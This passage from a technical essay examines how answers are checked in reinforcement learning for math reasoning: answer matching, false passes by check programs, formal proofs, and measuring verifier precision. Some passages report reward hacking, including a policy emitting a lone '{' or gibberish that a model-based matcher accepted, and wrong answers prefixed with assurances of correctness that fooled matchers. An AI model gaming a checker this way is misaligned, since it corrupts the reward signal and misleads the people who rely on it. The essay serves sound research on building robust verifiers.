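The damage is limited, because a rollout with flag 0 keeps its ordinary single vote. But a correct answer whose checks crash does not get the extra votes, and a rule that discarded every rollout with flag 0 would discard it too. The flag also makes a weak verifier hard to diagnose. If 70% of rollouts receive a 0, the policy may be making many mistakes or the coding model may be writing programs that do not run, and these problems need different fixes.

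Zhou and colleagues' "uncertain" label is closer to what is needed, although it covers cases where the model could not produce a check, not cases where the program failed. Storing the reason for each missing verdict and requesting a new program after a crash would take little work, and because the coding model samples its output at random, a second attempt may well run. Timeouts, however, will probably occur mostly on problems with large search spaces, where a second enumeration would be just as slow and only a different method would help.

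### Comparing the output with the answer

Comparing the program's output with the rollout's final answer is trivial when both are 23. It is harder when the program prints 0.7777777777777778 and the rollout ends in 7/9, or when one gives a root as 1/√2 and the other gives it as √2/2. Converting both roots to decimals may still leave them unequal, because in ordinary Python arithmetic they differ in the sixteenth digit.

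Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much the details of answer checking can affect scores. The company had graded models on 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems with a comparison program that failed to match 1/3 with 0.333333, "k = 1" with 1, or {1} ∪ {1, 4} with {1, 4}. The program could not read many intervals and matrices, and it often failed to find the answer if the model had not used one prescribed closing sentence. Hugging Face replaced it with Math-Verify, an open-source library that converts both expressions to symbolic form before comparing them. The average model then received credit for 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek models nearly tripled, mainly because they put their answers in a box that the old program could not read.

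No general rule can compare some answers correctly, because the right comparison depends on the question. The pair (1, 2) differs from (2, 1) if the problem asks for a point, but not if it asks for the two roots of an equation. In the test cases in HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of a grading tool, these two pairs match only when the user turns on comparison as sets.

Tolerances involve a similar choice. The same tool allows a relative difference of one part in a billion by default, so 0.333333 does not count as 1/3, because it differs by about one part in a million. A looser tolerance would accept rounded decimals but also some wrong answers. At one part in a thousand, 1001 would count as equal to 1002. It is safer to require exact equality for whole numbers and fractions and to apply a tolerance only where the problem asks for a decimal. Check programs that use `fractions`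 or `sympy` avoid much of the difficulty by printing exact values.

The comparison also has to handle two notations, because rollouts usually contain mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, while check programs print Python expressions. Math-Verify can read both, but according to its documentation, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, LaTeX must be inside a LaTeX environment, such as a pair of dollar signs. A bare LaTeX fraction extracted from a rollout may therefore fail to parse. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* adds that Math-Verify can make mistakes on problems with several answers, and that parsing a reference answer directly can alter the expression.

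Verdicts can also depend on which software is installed. The reward function for MATH problems in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library compares expressions symbolically if Math-Verify is installed. Otherwise it compares them as text, so 1/2 and 0.5 no longer match. Symbolic comparisons can take extremely long, so the grading package symeval stops them after five seconds by default, which also leaves those answers without a verdict.

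### How often answer matching goes wrong

Programs that compare answers by fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but the share of correct answers they accept depends heavily on the problems. Huang and colleagues tested this on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. They used GPT-4o's judgement as the standard, after finding that it agreed closely with two human graders on 1,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each program accepted. Skywork-OR1 is a harder set of mathematics problems than MATH, and WebInstruct-Verified covers other fields such as physics and finance.

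| Comparison program | MATH | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl (mostly text matching) | 92 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 88 | 47 |

A human reader would easily recognize many of the missed answers as correct. In one problem, the model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for "n choose 4". The miss rate was also higher for stronger models, because they solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated expressions.

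A language model can recognise such equivalences, and it takes the least compute when it checks only the answers that a rule-based program has rejected. Huang and colleagues' hybrid uses a small model in this way. With general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers, the hybrid accepted 98% of the correct answers on Skywork-OR1, compared with 88% for Math-Verify alone. About 98% of the answers the hybrid accepted were correct, nearly the same share as for Math-Verify alone.

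Better matching also helped when training used reference answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks when Math-Verify alone supplied the rewards, and 57.3% when a small general-purpose reasoning model also rechecked the answers Math-Verify had rejected. Rechecking increased training time by about 26%.

Model-based matching introduces a new weakness because the policy writes part of the text that the matching model reads. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small reasoning model to compare answers, which improved its accuracy on a fixed test set. During reinforcement learning, however, the rewards it gave rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to produce a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the matching model accepted as a correct answer.

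They then attacked a range of matching models with wrong answers designed to mislead. General-verifier accepted 22% of the wrong answers that opened with phrases such as an assurance that the answer was correct. Models that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. One of them, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of the wrong answers in each of six kinds of attack. When it gave the second opinion in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

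According to newer results, the choice of matcher should depend mainly on the form of the answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether two expressions were equivalent, and had people decide. O3 was right in 94% of them and Math-Verify in 6%. The test left out every case on which the two agreed, so these figures don't measure overall accuracy, but they show that o3 is more reliable when the two disagree. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run alongside training, agreed with the human judgement in 92% of the cases.

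The same group trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets, using three different matchers. Answers in DeepScaleR are mostly numerical, while those in the group's own Principia Collection are all equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The table shows average accuracy on a mixture of benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 13.3%.

| Matcher | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
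|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of matcher changed results by less than two points when answers were numerical, but it determined whether training worked at all when answers were more complex. Surprisingly, training with general-verifier left the policy worse than before, even though general-verifier had agreed with people in 83% of the disputed cases. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even slight imperfections in a matcher can ruin a training run. Huang and colleagues' attacks succeeded easily, so another possible explanation is that the policy learned to exploit the matcher.

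Comparing answers is barely a problem on AIME, T³RL's hardest benchmark, because every answer is a whole number between 0 and 999. A rule-based comparison is enough there, and adding a language model would only create something for the policy to exploit. For symbolic answers, it is better to combine rules with a language model, preferably one that gives its verdict directly. A person should also spot-check the verdicts. Zhu and Kang read 100 of their GPT-5 model's equivalence judgments and found no errors, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

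### Matching answers within the vote

The vote needs the same care, because equivalent answers must be counted together. Suppose four rollouts end in a wrong answer of 1/3, three in the correct 1/2 and two in 0.5. Five rollouts are correct, but a program that compares answers as text would count 1/2 and 0.5 separately and choose 1/3. T³RL's published pseudo-code adds up votes for each extracted answer and gives rewards by testing for equality with the winner. It therefore works as intended only if the extraction step converts equivalent answers to a single form.

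Using a language model to group answers can also produce inconsistent judgements. To label their training set, Aggarwal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem from GPT-OSS-120B and used the same model to judge whether each pair was equivalent. Sometimes it judged the first answer equivalent to the second and the second equivalent to the third, but not the first equivalent to the third. Equivalence is transitive, so at least one of the three judgements must have been wrong.

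They kept a judgement that two answers were equivalent only if it was sufficiently consistent with how both compared with the other six. They merged the remaining matches into groups and accepted a label only if at least five of the eight answers fell into one group. This is stricter than an ordinary majority vote, which an answer can win with less than half of the votes, and it makes the labels less dependent on any single comparison. Together with an earlier filter for badly posed problems, the rule reduced the set from 382,920 to 248,748 problems.

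## When the program agrees and the answer is still wrong

Running a check program shows only what that program printed. Whether the output answers the problem depends on code that a language model wrote and nobody has read. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, train a model to write its solutions as Python functions, so they separately score whether the program's output equals the reported answer and whether the reported answer equals the answer key. The output and the reported answer can match even when both are wrong, and a method without an answer key has only the first score.

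In T³RL, a wrong answer passes only if the program prints the same wrong answer. Unrelated mistakes seldom match. A faulty program that printed a random whole number between 0 and 999, the range of AIME answers, would match a given wrong answer one time in a thousand. Most false passes therefore come from something the solution and the program share. Programs that print only `True` or `False` are more prone to false passes, because a test that is too lenient can accept many different wrong answers.

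### Copied answers

The simplest way for a program to match the rollout's answer is to copy it. Liao and colleagues saw this when they used a 0.5-billion-parameter coding model to check answers from a policy of the same size. One problem asked how many starting patterns of a grid turn into a single filled square in the centre. The rollout's answer was 1, and the verifier's program was a few comments about neighbouring squares followed by `print(1)`. The program calculated nothing, so it would have passed that answer even if it was wrong. The prompt forbade hard-coded values, but the small model often failed to follow it.

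| Training of Qwen2.5-0.5B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Majority vote | 0.4 | 12.0 | 34.6 | 15.7 |
| T³RL with the 0.5B verifier | 0.0 | 10.8 | 32.0 | 14.3 |

The policy did slightly worse on all three benchmarks with the check than with plain voting. Averages elsewhere in the paper typically vary by one or two points between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign that the check helped.

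Copying would be harmless if the model did it every time, because every vote would be multiplied by the same factor. It does harm when some programs copy the answer and others are broken in the ways described earlier, because the extra votes are then distributed almost at random. Suppose five rollouts have the correct answer and three share a wrong one. If each rollout passes with probability one half, and a pass multiplies its vote by five, the wrong answer wins about 14% of the time, although it would lose an unweighted vote 5–3.

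A model given only the problem cannot copy the answer. It also needs to write only one program per question instead of 64, which saves compute. However, it gets no hint about the method, and one faulty program affects the verdict on every rollout for that question. Writing three or four programs per question would restore some protection against such faults and use moderately more compute.

If the verifier sees the solutions, comparing the programs' outputs can reveal copying without an answer key. All 64 programs address the same problem, so those that recompute the answer should mostly print the same result. If the outputs instead vary with the rollouts' answers, the model is probably copying or translating the solutions.

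### Shared misreadings

Hiding the solution doesn't help if the model that writes the program misreads the problem in the same way as the policy. Consider the number of ways to write 10 as a sum of two positive integers when order does not matter. The answer is 5, from 1 + 9 to 5 + 5. A rollout that counts 1 + 9 and 9 + 1 separately gets 9, and so does this program:

```python
print(sum(1 for a in range(1, 10) for b in range(1, 10) if a + b == 10))
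```

The arithmetic is right, but it answers a different question. Adding the condition `a <= b` would give 5.

The solution and the program can also share a mathematical mistake. Liu and Xie constructed an example in which n is a random whole number from 1 to 2023! and the task is to find the probability that nⁿ + 50 and n + 1 have no common factor above 1. Dividing n by n + 1 leaves a remainder equivalent to −1, so one can replace nⁿ with (−1)ⁿ. The question becomes whether n + 1 shares a factor above 1 with 51 if n is even, or with 49 if n is odd. A solution that uses 49 in both cases gets 6/7, but the correct probability is 265/357. The program that implements this solution runs without error and also gives 6/7, so the wrong answer passes the check.

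Checking n = 2 is enough to expose the mistake. The two numbers are then 54 and 3, which share the factor 3, but the faulty rule gives no common factor. A second program that skips the simplification would also catch it. The pattern repeats every 714 values of n, and calculating the common factor directly for n = 1 to 714 gives 530 cases with no common factor, a proportion of 265/357.

Checking an answer with two different methods is a better safeguard than running the same method twice, but it requires a second program, and the direct method may be too slow. Requiring an answer to pass both checks also rejects more correct answers. If each of two independent checks passes 10% of wrong answers and 80% of correct ones, then 1% of wrong answers and 64% of correct ones pass both. If both checks rest on the same misreading of the problem, wrong answers that depend on that misreading will pass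 both.

Several different models provide fewer independent checks than there are models. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the verdicts of nine leading language models, used as judges, carried about as much information as two independent votes. These models judged answers directly instead of writing programs, but a model that misreads a problem when judging an answer would probably also misread it when writing a program.

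It is hard to tell whether a model is worse at catching its own mistakes than other models' mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions to difficult mathematics problems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at rejecting errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so they may simply have been harder to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies medical questions about images, makes a stricter comparison. It tests whether a model accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier is and how convincing each model's errors are.

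Results from T³RL give limited support for using a separate verifier. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy, the score on AIME 2024 after training was 20.8% when another model wrote the checks and 16.7% when the policy wrote its own. For two other policies, the difference was only 0.2 points. The separate model specialised in code, so the larger difference may be due to its better programming rather than its independence.

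### Searches that stop too early

The expression n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A model asked whether it is always prime might notice this pattern and answer yes. The following program appears to confirm it:

```python
from sympy import isprime
print(all(isprime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(40)))
```

It prints `True`, because Python's `range(40)` ends at 39. At n = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

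A longer search catches early exceptions, but some come very late. The smallest positive integers that satisfy x² − 61y² = 1 are x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program that tried every positive y up to a million would find no solution, so its result would match a rollout's incorrect answer that none exists.

An unsuccessful search settles the question only if there is a reason no case outside the range can matter. In the common-factor problem, the pattern repeats every 714 numbers, so checking 714 consecutive numbers covers all the rest. Without such an argument, it is safer to record an unsuccessful search as "no verdict", although fewer problems then get a verdict. A search that finds a solution or a counterexample is conclusive, however short its range.

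### Rounding errors

Python stores ordinary decimals as double-precision numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Above 2⁵³, or roughly 9 × 10¹⁵, all double-precision numbers are integers. The quantity e^(π√163), about 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925, is not an integer, but it falls in a range where consecutive double-precision numbers are 32 apart. A program that calculates it in double precision and tests whether the result is an integer therefore prints `True`, as it would for any number of that size.

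SymPy can compute the value to 40 digits, which shows that it is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ below the nearest integer. Extra digits slow the calculation, and whoever writes the program has to anticipate how many it needs. Extra digits can prove that two numbers differ but not that they are equal, because two numbers that agree to 40 digits may still differ at the 41st.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors for whole numbers, fractions and many expressions with roots, but it can become very slow as expressions grow. Rounding produces false passes mainly in yes-or-no tests and in comparisons with a loose tolerance. If a program has to print the answer itself, a rounding error is more likely to make a correct answer fail than to match a wrong one.

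### Hidden assumptions in symbolic algebra

Exact algebra can also give a wrong result if the program makes an assumption that the problem doesn't. Suppose a problem asks how many real numbers satisfy x² = 4. SymPy's solver returns −2 and 2, but only 2 if the program declares x to be positive. A program might include this declaration so that SymPy simplifies √(x²) to x. If a rollout misses the negative solution and answers 1, the program's count will match that wrong answer.

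The mistake can also be in the library. In early 2023, SymPy gave 0 for the integral of sin(x) · atan2(sin(x), cos(x)) from −π to π. The function atan2 returns the angle of a direction, which is x between these limits. The integrand is therefore x sin(x), which is never negative here, and the integral is 2π. SymPy's antiderivative was correct between the limits, but at −π atan2 returns π, because the two angles describe the same direction. The antiderivative therefore had the same value at both limits, and subtracting gave 0. A rollout that wrongly argued that the integral vanishes by symmetry would have passed.

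UBC's *Advice*, a help page on another algebra program, Maple, warns of the same problem and recommends comparing definite integrals with a numerical approximation. In the SymPy example, moving the lower limit by 0.001 and evaluating numerically gave 6.283, which is close to 2π and far from 0. This check usually takes little compute. It is unreliable for functions that oscillate rapidly or become infinite, and like any numerical comparison, it can only refute an exact result, not prove it.

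### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

A final-answer check also passes solutions that reach the right answer by invalid steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives several examples. Many competition problems ask for a sum m + n, so a solution that finds the wrong pair can still get credit if the sum is right, as with 9 + 20 and 7 + 22, which both equal 29. In another case, a model set up the wrong equation and derived x = −827, then stated the correct answer, x = 73, without deriving it.

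Even when the vote produces the correct pseudo-label, a rollout can reach that answer through invalid steps. GRPO reinforces those steps too, because it reinforces every token of a rewarded rollout.

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a right answer comes with an unsound solution. Graduate students with competition experience examined solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 (which a different team built), two models trained with final-answer rewards. Of 146 problems with a definite answer, the models got 117 right, but fewer than half of those solutions were sound.

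| Source of the problems | Correct answers | Share with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 | 53.8% |
| OpenMathReasoning, from an online forum | 52 | 57.7% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 | 0% |
| All | 117 | 49.6% |

One of the errors the students looked for was guessing a general rule from a few examples. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), another study of olympiad solutions, also found models relying on trial and error or on a small number of test cases. A checking program that tries the same small cases would agree with the models' answers.

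Newer models did better in physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. This is lower than the 50% in mathematics partly because marking was stricter in the earlier study. Guo's team counted logical gaps and unjustified conclusions as errors, while Yeadon's team accepted a plausible claim without proof if it was not false. The 16% is uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions.

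The obvious remedy is to read each step. Guo's team built a system that uses a language model to judge every step against the problem and the steps before it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for detecting flawed solutions from 75.9% to 83.4%. The system leaves calculation errors to other tools, so it would complement a check program well, but it needs a model call for every step of every rollout.

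A model that reads the reasoning should give its judgement before it learns the result of the code check. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer. Seeing the correct answer raised the share of solutions with a wrong final answer that the models flagged by 30 percentage points. It did not make them better at finding errors in solutions with a right final answer (the estimated change was a drop of 8 points, with a 95% interval from a 20-point drop to a 3-point gain).

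The team then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer had been certified as correct. The share of these flawed solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were shown the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were shown no answer. A check program that wrongly passes an answer could mislead a second reader in the same way, so that both checks fail.

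### Proofs and geometry

A proof has no final answer for a program to compare. Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The problem already gives the claim as true, and using a program to confirm it for a million values of n doesn't show whether the proof is valid. Proof tasks are common in advanced competitions. Of the 204 problems Guo's team drew from olympiads and similar sources, 58 required a proof.

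A program can check a geometry claim by placing a figure in coordinates and measuring it, but this doesn't prove the claim in general, because the figure may be a special case. For example, the line bisecting an angle of a triangle does not always meet the midpoint of the opposite side. In the triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the line from the top corner does meet the midpoint, because the triangle is symmetrical. A program that tests only this case would wrongly accept the claim that the line always meets the midpoint.

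Random triangles would refute it immediately, with almost no extra computation. For some true statements, random tests can come close to a proof. Many geometric claims, written in coordinates, amount to saying that a certain polynomial is zero everywhere. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere equals zero with probability at most d/N when each coordinate is chosen at random from N values. With degree 10 and a million possible values, one test in exact arithmetic would miss a false claim with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

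This still depends on translating the figure into the right coordinates and conditions. That is difficult, which may help explain why code-based verification raised GPT-4's accuracy on geometry by only 0.6 points in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. A test with random numbers also checks only the claim, not the written proof.

### What a formal proof adds

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A Lean proof can therefore establish a claim about infinitely many cases, which a finite search cannot do.

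*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. A numerical search can find the value 1,152 at x = 8 and y = 6, but it doesn't test the points between those it tries. The Lean proof shows that this point reaches 1,152 and that no other permitted point exceeds it.

However, the kernel checks only the formal statement, which somebody has to translate from the original problem. Anyone who misreads the question about sums to 10 can state in Lean that there are nine ordered pairs and give a valid proof. Software engineers know this limitation well. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, had to revise its formal specification extensively before it matched the intended behaviour.

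Even experts often get the translation wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have so far corrected 291 mistranslations in it.

| Cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the original text | 140 | leaving out a condition |
| Overlooking how Lean defines something | 103 | 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers |
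| Missing an unstated convention | 23 | the claim concerns only large numbers |
| Error in the source | 16 | "equal to" instead of "at most" |
| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | a bracket in the wrong place |

Small details can change a statement's meaning. In Lean, 1/2 × 2 is 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, where 1/2 rounds down to 0. One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it included the coefficients beyond the highest power. Those are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition. Any theorem that begins "if all coefficients are odd" would then be trivially true because its condition is never met, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

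Other mistranslations produce a meaningful statement that is easier than the original problem. *Discover and Prove* (2026), which re-examined existing benchmarks by hand, found statements that already contained the final answer, covered only part of the original claim or added helpful assumptions. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) lists a similar error, in which the formal version of an "if and only if" problem covers only one direction.

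Language models can translate problems into formal statements in bulk, but other models are poor at spotting their mistakes. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), an automated judge accepted 97.5% of one translation model's statements on a set of competition problems, while human readers accepted 62.7%. This is a serious problem for training, where nobody can read thousands of formal statements. Chen's team traced most of the wrong answers that their Lean-based check accepted to the translation and its automated tests, not to the proof checker.

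*Formal Conjectures* uses several safeguards against mistranslation. People who know both Lean and the subject review every contribution, and the collection includes 2,144 small test statements that check whether the definitions behave as expected. Automated provers also try to prove or disprove the main statements, and an unexpectedly easy success often exposes a mistranslation. A training pipeline can automate the tests and the attempted disproofs, although this requires extra proof searches, but it cannot have experts review every problem.

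### Correct answers that fail

Most of these safeguards make the check stricter, so more correct answers fail. A program may crash, run out of time or encode the problem incorrectly when the rollout interpreted it correctly. In Lean, a correct answer fails whenever the automated prover finds no proof. Chen's team could confirm only about 30% of correct answers with one proof attempt, but nearly 90% with 16.

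New tests can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of programming tasks in which language models wrote additional tests to catch faulty code. About 62% of these tests were defective and rejected a solution known to be correct.

In T³RL's weighted vote, failed checks do little harm if they affect all answers equally. They do more harm when correct answers fail because their programs crash, while a wrong answer passes because its program repeats its mistake. The check then adds weight to the wrong answer when it should have corrected the majority.

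## Measuring how reliable the check is

The hundred or so labelled problems used to measure how often the majority vote is wrong can also be used to measure how often the verifier is wrong. The policy generates, say, eight rollouts for each problem, with the same sampling settings as in training. The verifier checks them without access to the reference answers. A program then compares each final answer with the reference, so every rollout has a verdict and is known to have a right or wrong final answer. The counts go into a two-by-two table, shown here with invented numbers for 800 rollouts.

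| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Failed | 80 | 520 | 600 |
| Total | 160 | 640 | 800 |

Precision is the share of verified rollouts whose answer is correct, or 80/200 = 40%. Recall is the share of correct rollouts that the verifier passes, or 80/160 = 50%. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong rollouts that it passes, or 120/640 = 19%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, or 600/800 = 75%. Precision and the false-pass rate are easy to confuse. The 120 wrong rollouts that passed are 19% of the wrong rollouts but 60% of the verified ones.

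Crashes and timeouts need their own row because they are missing verdicts. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested four answer-comparison programs on correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. One program accepted only 87.3% of them but rejected none, returning no verdict on the rest. Counting crashes as rejections can also make a verifier look more reliable than it is. If it crashes on every wrong answer, its measured false-pass rate is 0%.

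A few dozen of the apparent false passes are worth reading, because some will come from errors in the key or from the comparison program failing to recognise a correct answer. Both make the verifier look worse than it is.

### How far to trust the estimate

With 200 verified rollouts and a precision of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the true precision extends about twice that far on either side, from 33% to 47%. Halving this 7-point margin takes four times as many verified rollouts.

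Even 7 points is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the rollouts are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared the answers in 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B with reference answers. The comparison program's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group. For m rollouts per problem with correlation ρ, the number of independent rollouts that would carry the same information is

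effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 8 and ρ = 0.53, this gives 1.7. Nobody has published the corresponding correlation for check programs. If it were similar, and the 200 verified rollouts came from 25 problems with eight each, they would be equivalent to about 42 independent ones and the margin would be 15 points. Xin points out that part of the correlation arises because some problems are harder than others. The margin widens whatever the cause.

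For a given total number of rollouts, using more problems with fewer rollouts each is better, as far as the supply of reference answers allows. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole problems with all their rollouts, because resampling individual rollouts would treat eight attempts at one problem as eight separate pieces of evidence.

### Published figures

The precision of published verifiers ranges from 25% to 98%. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-4 Code Interpreter verified its own answer as "true", the answer was correct 95.88% of the time on average. This precision was 22.3 points higher than the model's overall accuracy, and recall was 5.6 points higher, which implies an accuracy of about 74% and a recall of about 79%.

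*RIDE* (2025) gives figures for a newer model, GPT-5-mini, judging Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions without reference answers. Chen and colleagues compared their Lean pipeline with a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the MATH training problems. Liao and colleagues evaluated T³RL's checks, which came from a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, on rollouts from three policies.

| Verifier | Source of the answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
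|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | itself | not given | 95.9 | about 79 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 85.7 | 98.0 | 79.2 |
| Lean pipeline | policy in training | not given | 84.5 | 88.0 |
| Language-model judge | policy in training | not given | 75.9 | 96.1 |
| T³RL's 1.5B checker | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2 | 39.4 | 51.5 |
| T³RL's 1.5B checker | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.3 | 38.2 | 59.1 |
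| T³RL's 1.5B checker | Qwen3-4B | 75.0 | 25.0 | 40.7 |

The Lean pipeline and the judge are the easiest to compare. If both assessed the same answers, for every 100 correct answers in the set, the Lean pipeline passed 88 of them along with 16 wrong answers, and the judge passed 96 along with 31 wrong answers. The judge missed fewer correct answers but passed almost twice as many wrong ones.

Comparisons further down the table are less direct, because precision depends on how many answers were correct before the check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the relationship, where p is the share of correct answers, r the recall and f the false-pass rate:

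precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

A verifier with a recall of 80% and a false-pass rate of 10% has a precision of 96% if three quarters of the answers are correct. If only 21% are correct, the same verifier's precision falls to 68%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that its own results on programming tasks may be affected in the same way. A verifier with 4 billion parameters had lower precision than one with 30 billion, but each judged a different policy, so part of the difference may come from the policies.

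### Working backwards from T³RL's figures

Liao and colleagues do not report the share of correct rollouts or the false-pass rate, but both can be calculated from the other three figures. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an accuracy of 73.2% means that 26.8% of the verdicts were wrong, either because a correct rollout failed or because a wrong one passed.

1. Let p be the share of rollouts that are correct. Since recall is 51.5%, correct rollouts that failed make up 0.485p of the total, and correct rollouts that passed make up 0.515p.
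2. Since precision is 39.4%, there were 60.6/39.4 = 1.54 wrong passes for every correct one. Wrong rollouts that passed therefore make up 1.54 × 0.515p = 0.792p.
3. Together the errors are 1.277p = 0.268, so p = 0.21.
4. Wrong passes are then 0.792 × 0.21 = 0.166 of all rollouts. Dividing by the 0.79 that are wrong gives a false-pass rate of 21%.

About 21% of the rollouts were correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would have an accuracy of about 79%, higher than the real verifier's 73.2%. It would also be useless, because it would give every rollout the same reward. Accuracy is therefore the wrong summary when most answers are wrong, because a verifier can score well by rejecting almost everything.

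A pass from the real verifier raises the chance that a rollout is correct from 21% to 39%, so 61% of the rollouts that pass are still wrong. A fail lowers the chance to 14%. The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-pass rate, measures the strength of a pass. Here it is 51.5/21 ≈ 2.4, so a pass multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.4.

The same calculation works for the other two policies and for GPT-5-mini. The estimate for GPT-4 Code Interpreter is rougher because its published precision and recall leave out the answers it marked "uncertain". The last column shows what each verifier's precision would be if 21% of the answers were correct and its recall and false-pass rate stayed the same.

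| Verifier and source of the answers | Correct answers | False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 21% were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T³RL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21% | 21% | 2.4 | 39% |
| T³RL, Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 23% | 2.5 | 40% |
| T³RL, Qwen3-4B | 14% | 20% | 2.1 | 36% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter, itself | 74% | 9% | 8 | 69% |
| GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64% | 3% | 27 | 88% |

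Of T³RL's three results, the one for Qwen3-4B has the highest accuracy but the weakest evidence. Its accuracy is high only because 86% of the rollouts were wrong and the verifier rejected most of them. Its precision is low, at 25%, also mostly because few rollouts were correct. If 21% had been correct, its precision would be close to that of the other two results.

The large models remain clearly better after this adjustment, although the last column probably overstates their performance. A set on which only 21% of answers are correct would contain harder problems, and the models' recall and false-pass rate would probably be worse on those.

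Liao and colleagues give no sample sizes, so small differences among T³RL's three results may be noise. The smallest sample that would produce exactly the percentages for Qwen3-4B is 196 rollouts, with 44 passing the check and 11 of those correct. The real sample may have been several times larger. With only 196 rollouts, the 95% interval for the precision would run from about 15% to 39%, before allowing for correlation between rollouts on the same problem.

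### Where the errors fall

An average error rate can hide a simple pattern in the errors. One of the programs in *Where the Verifier Fails* accepted 16.0% of wrong answers that differed from the correct one by 1, with a 95% interval from 14.1% to 18.1%. The interval is narrow, but the acceptance rate was 0% when the correct answer was below 10,000 and 100% when it was 10,000 or more, because the program tolerated a relative difference of one part in 10,000. Testing only on problems with correct answers below 10,000 would have revealed none of these errors.

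As with wrong majority labels, mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm in training than scattered ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add decimal numbers, using rewards from a deliberately faulty verifier. Moderate random errors mainly slowed learning. When the verifier accepted any wrong answer within a certain distance of the true one, accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted wrong answers only on one side of the true value, it passed fewer of them at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

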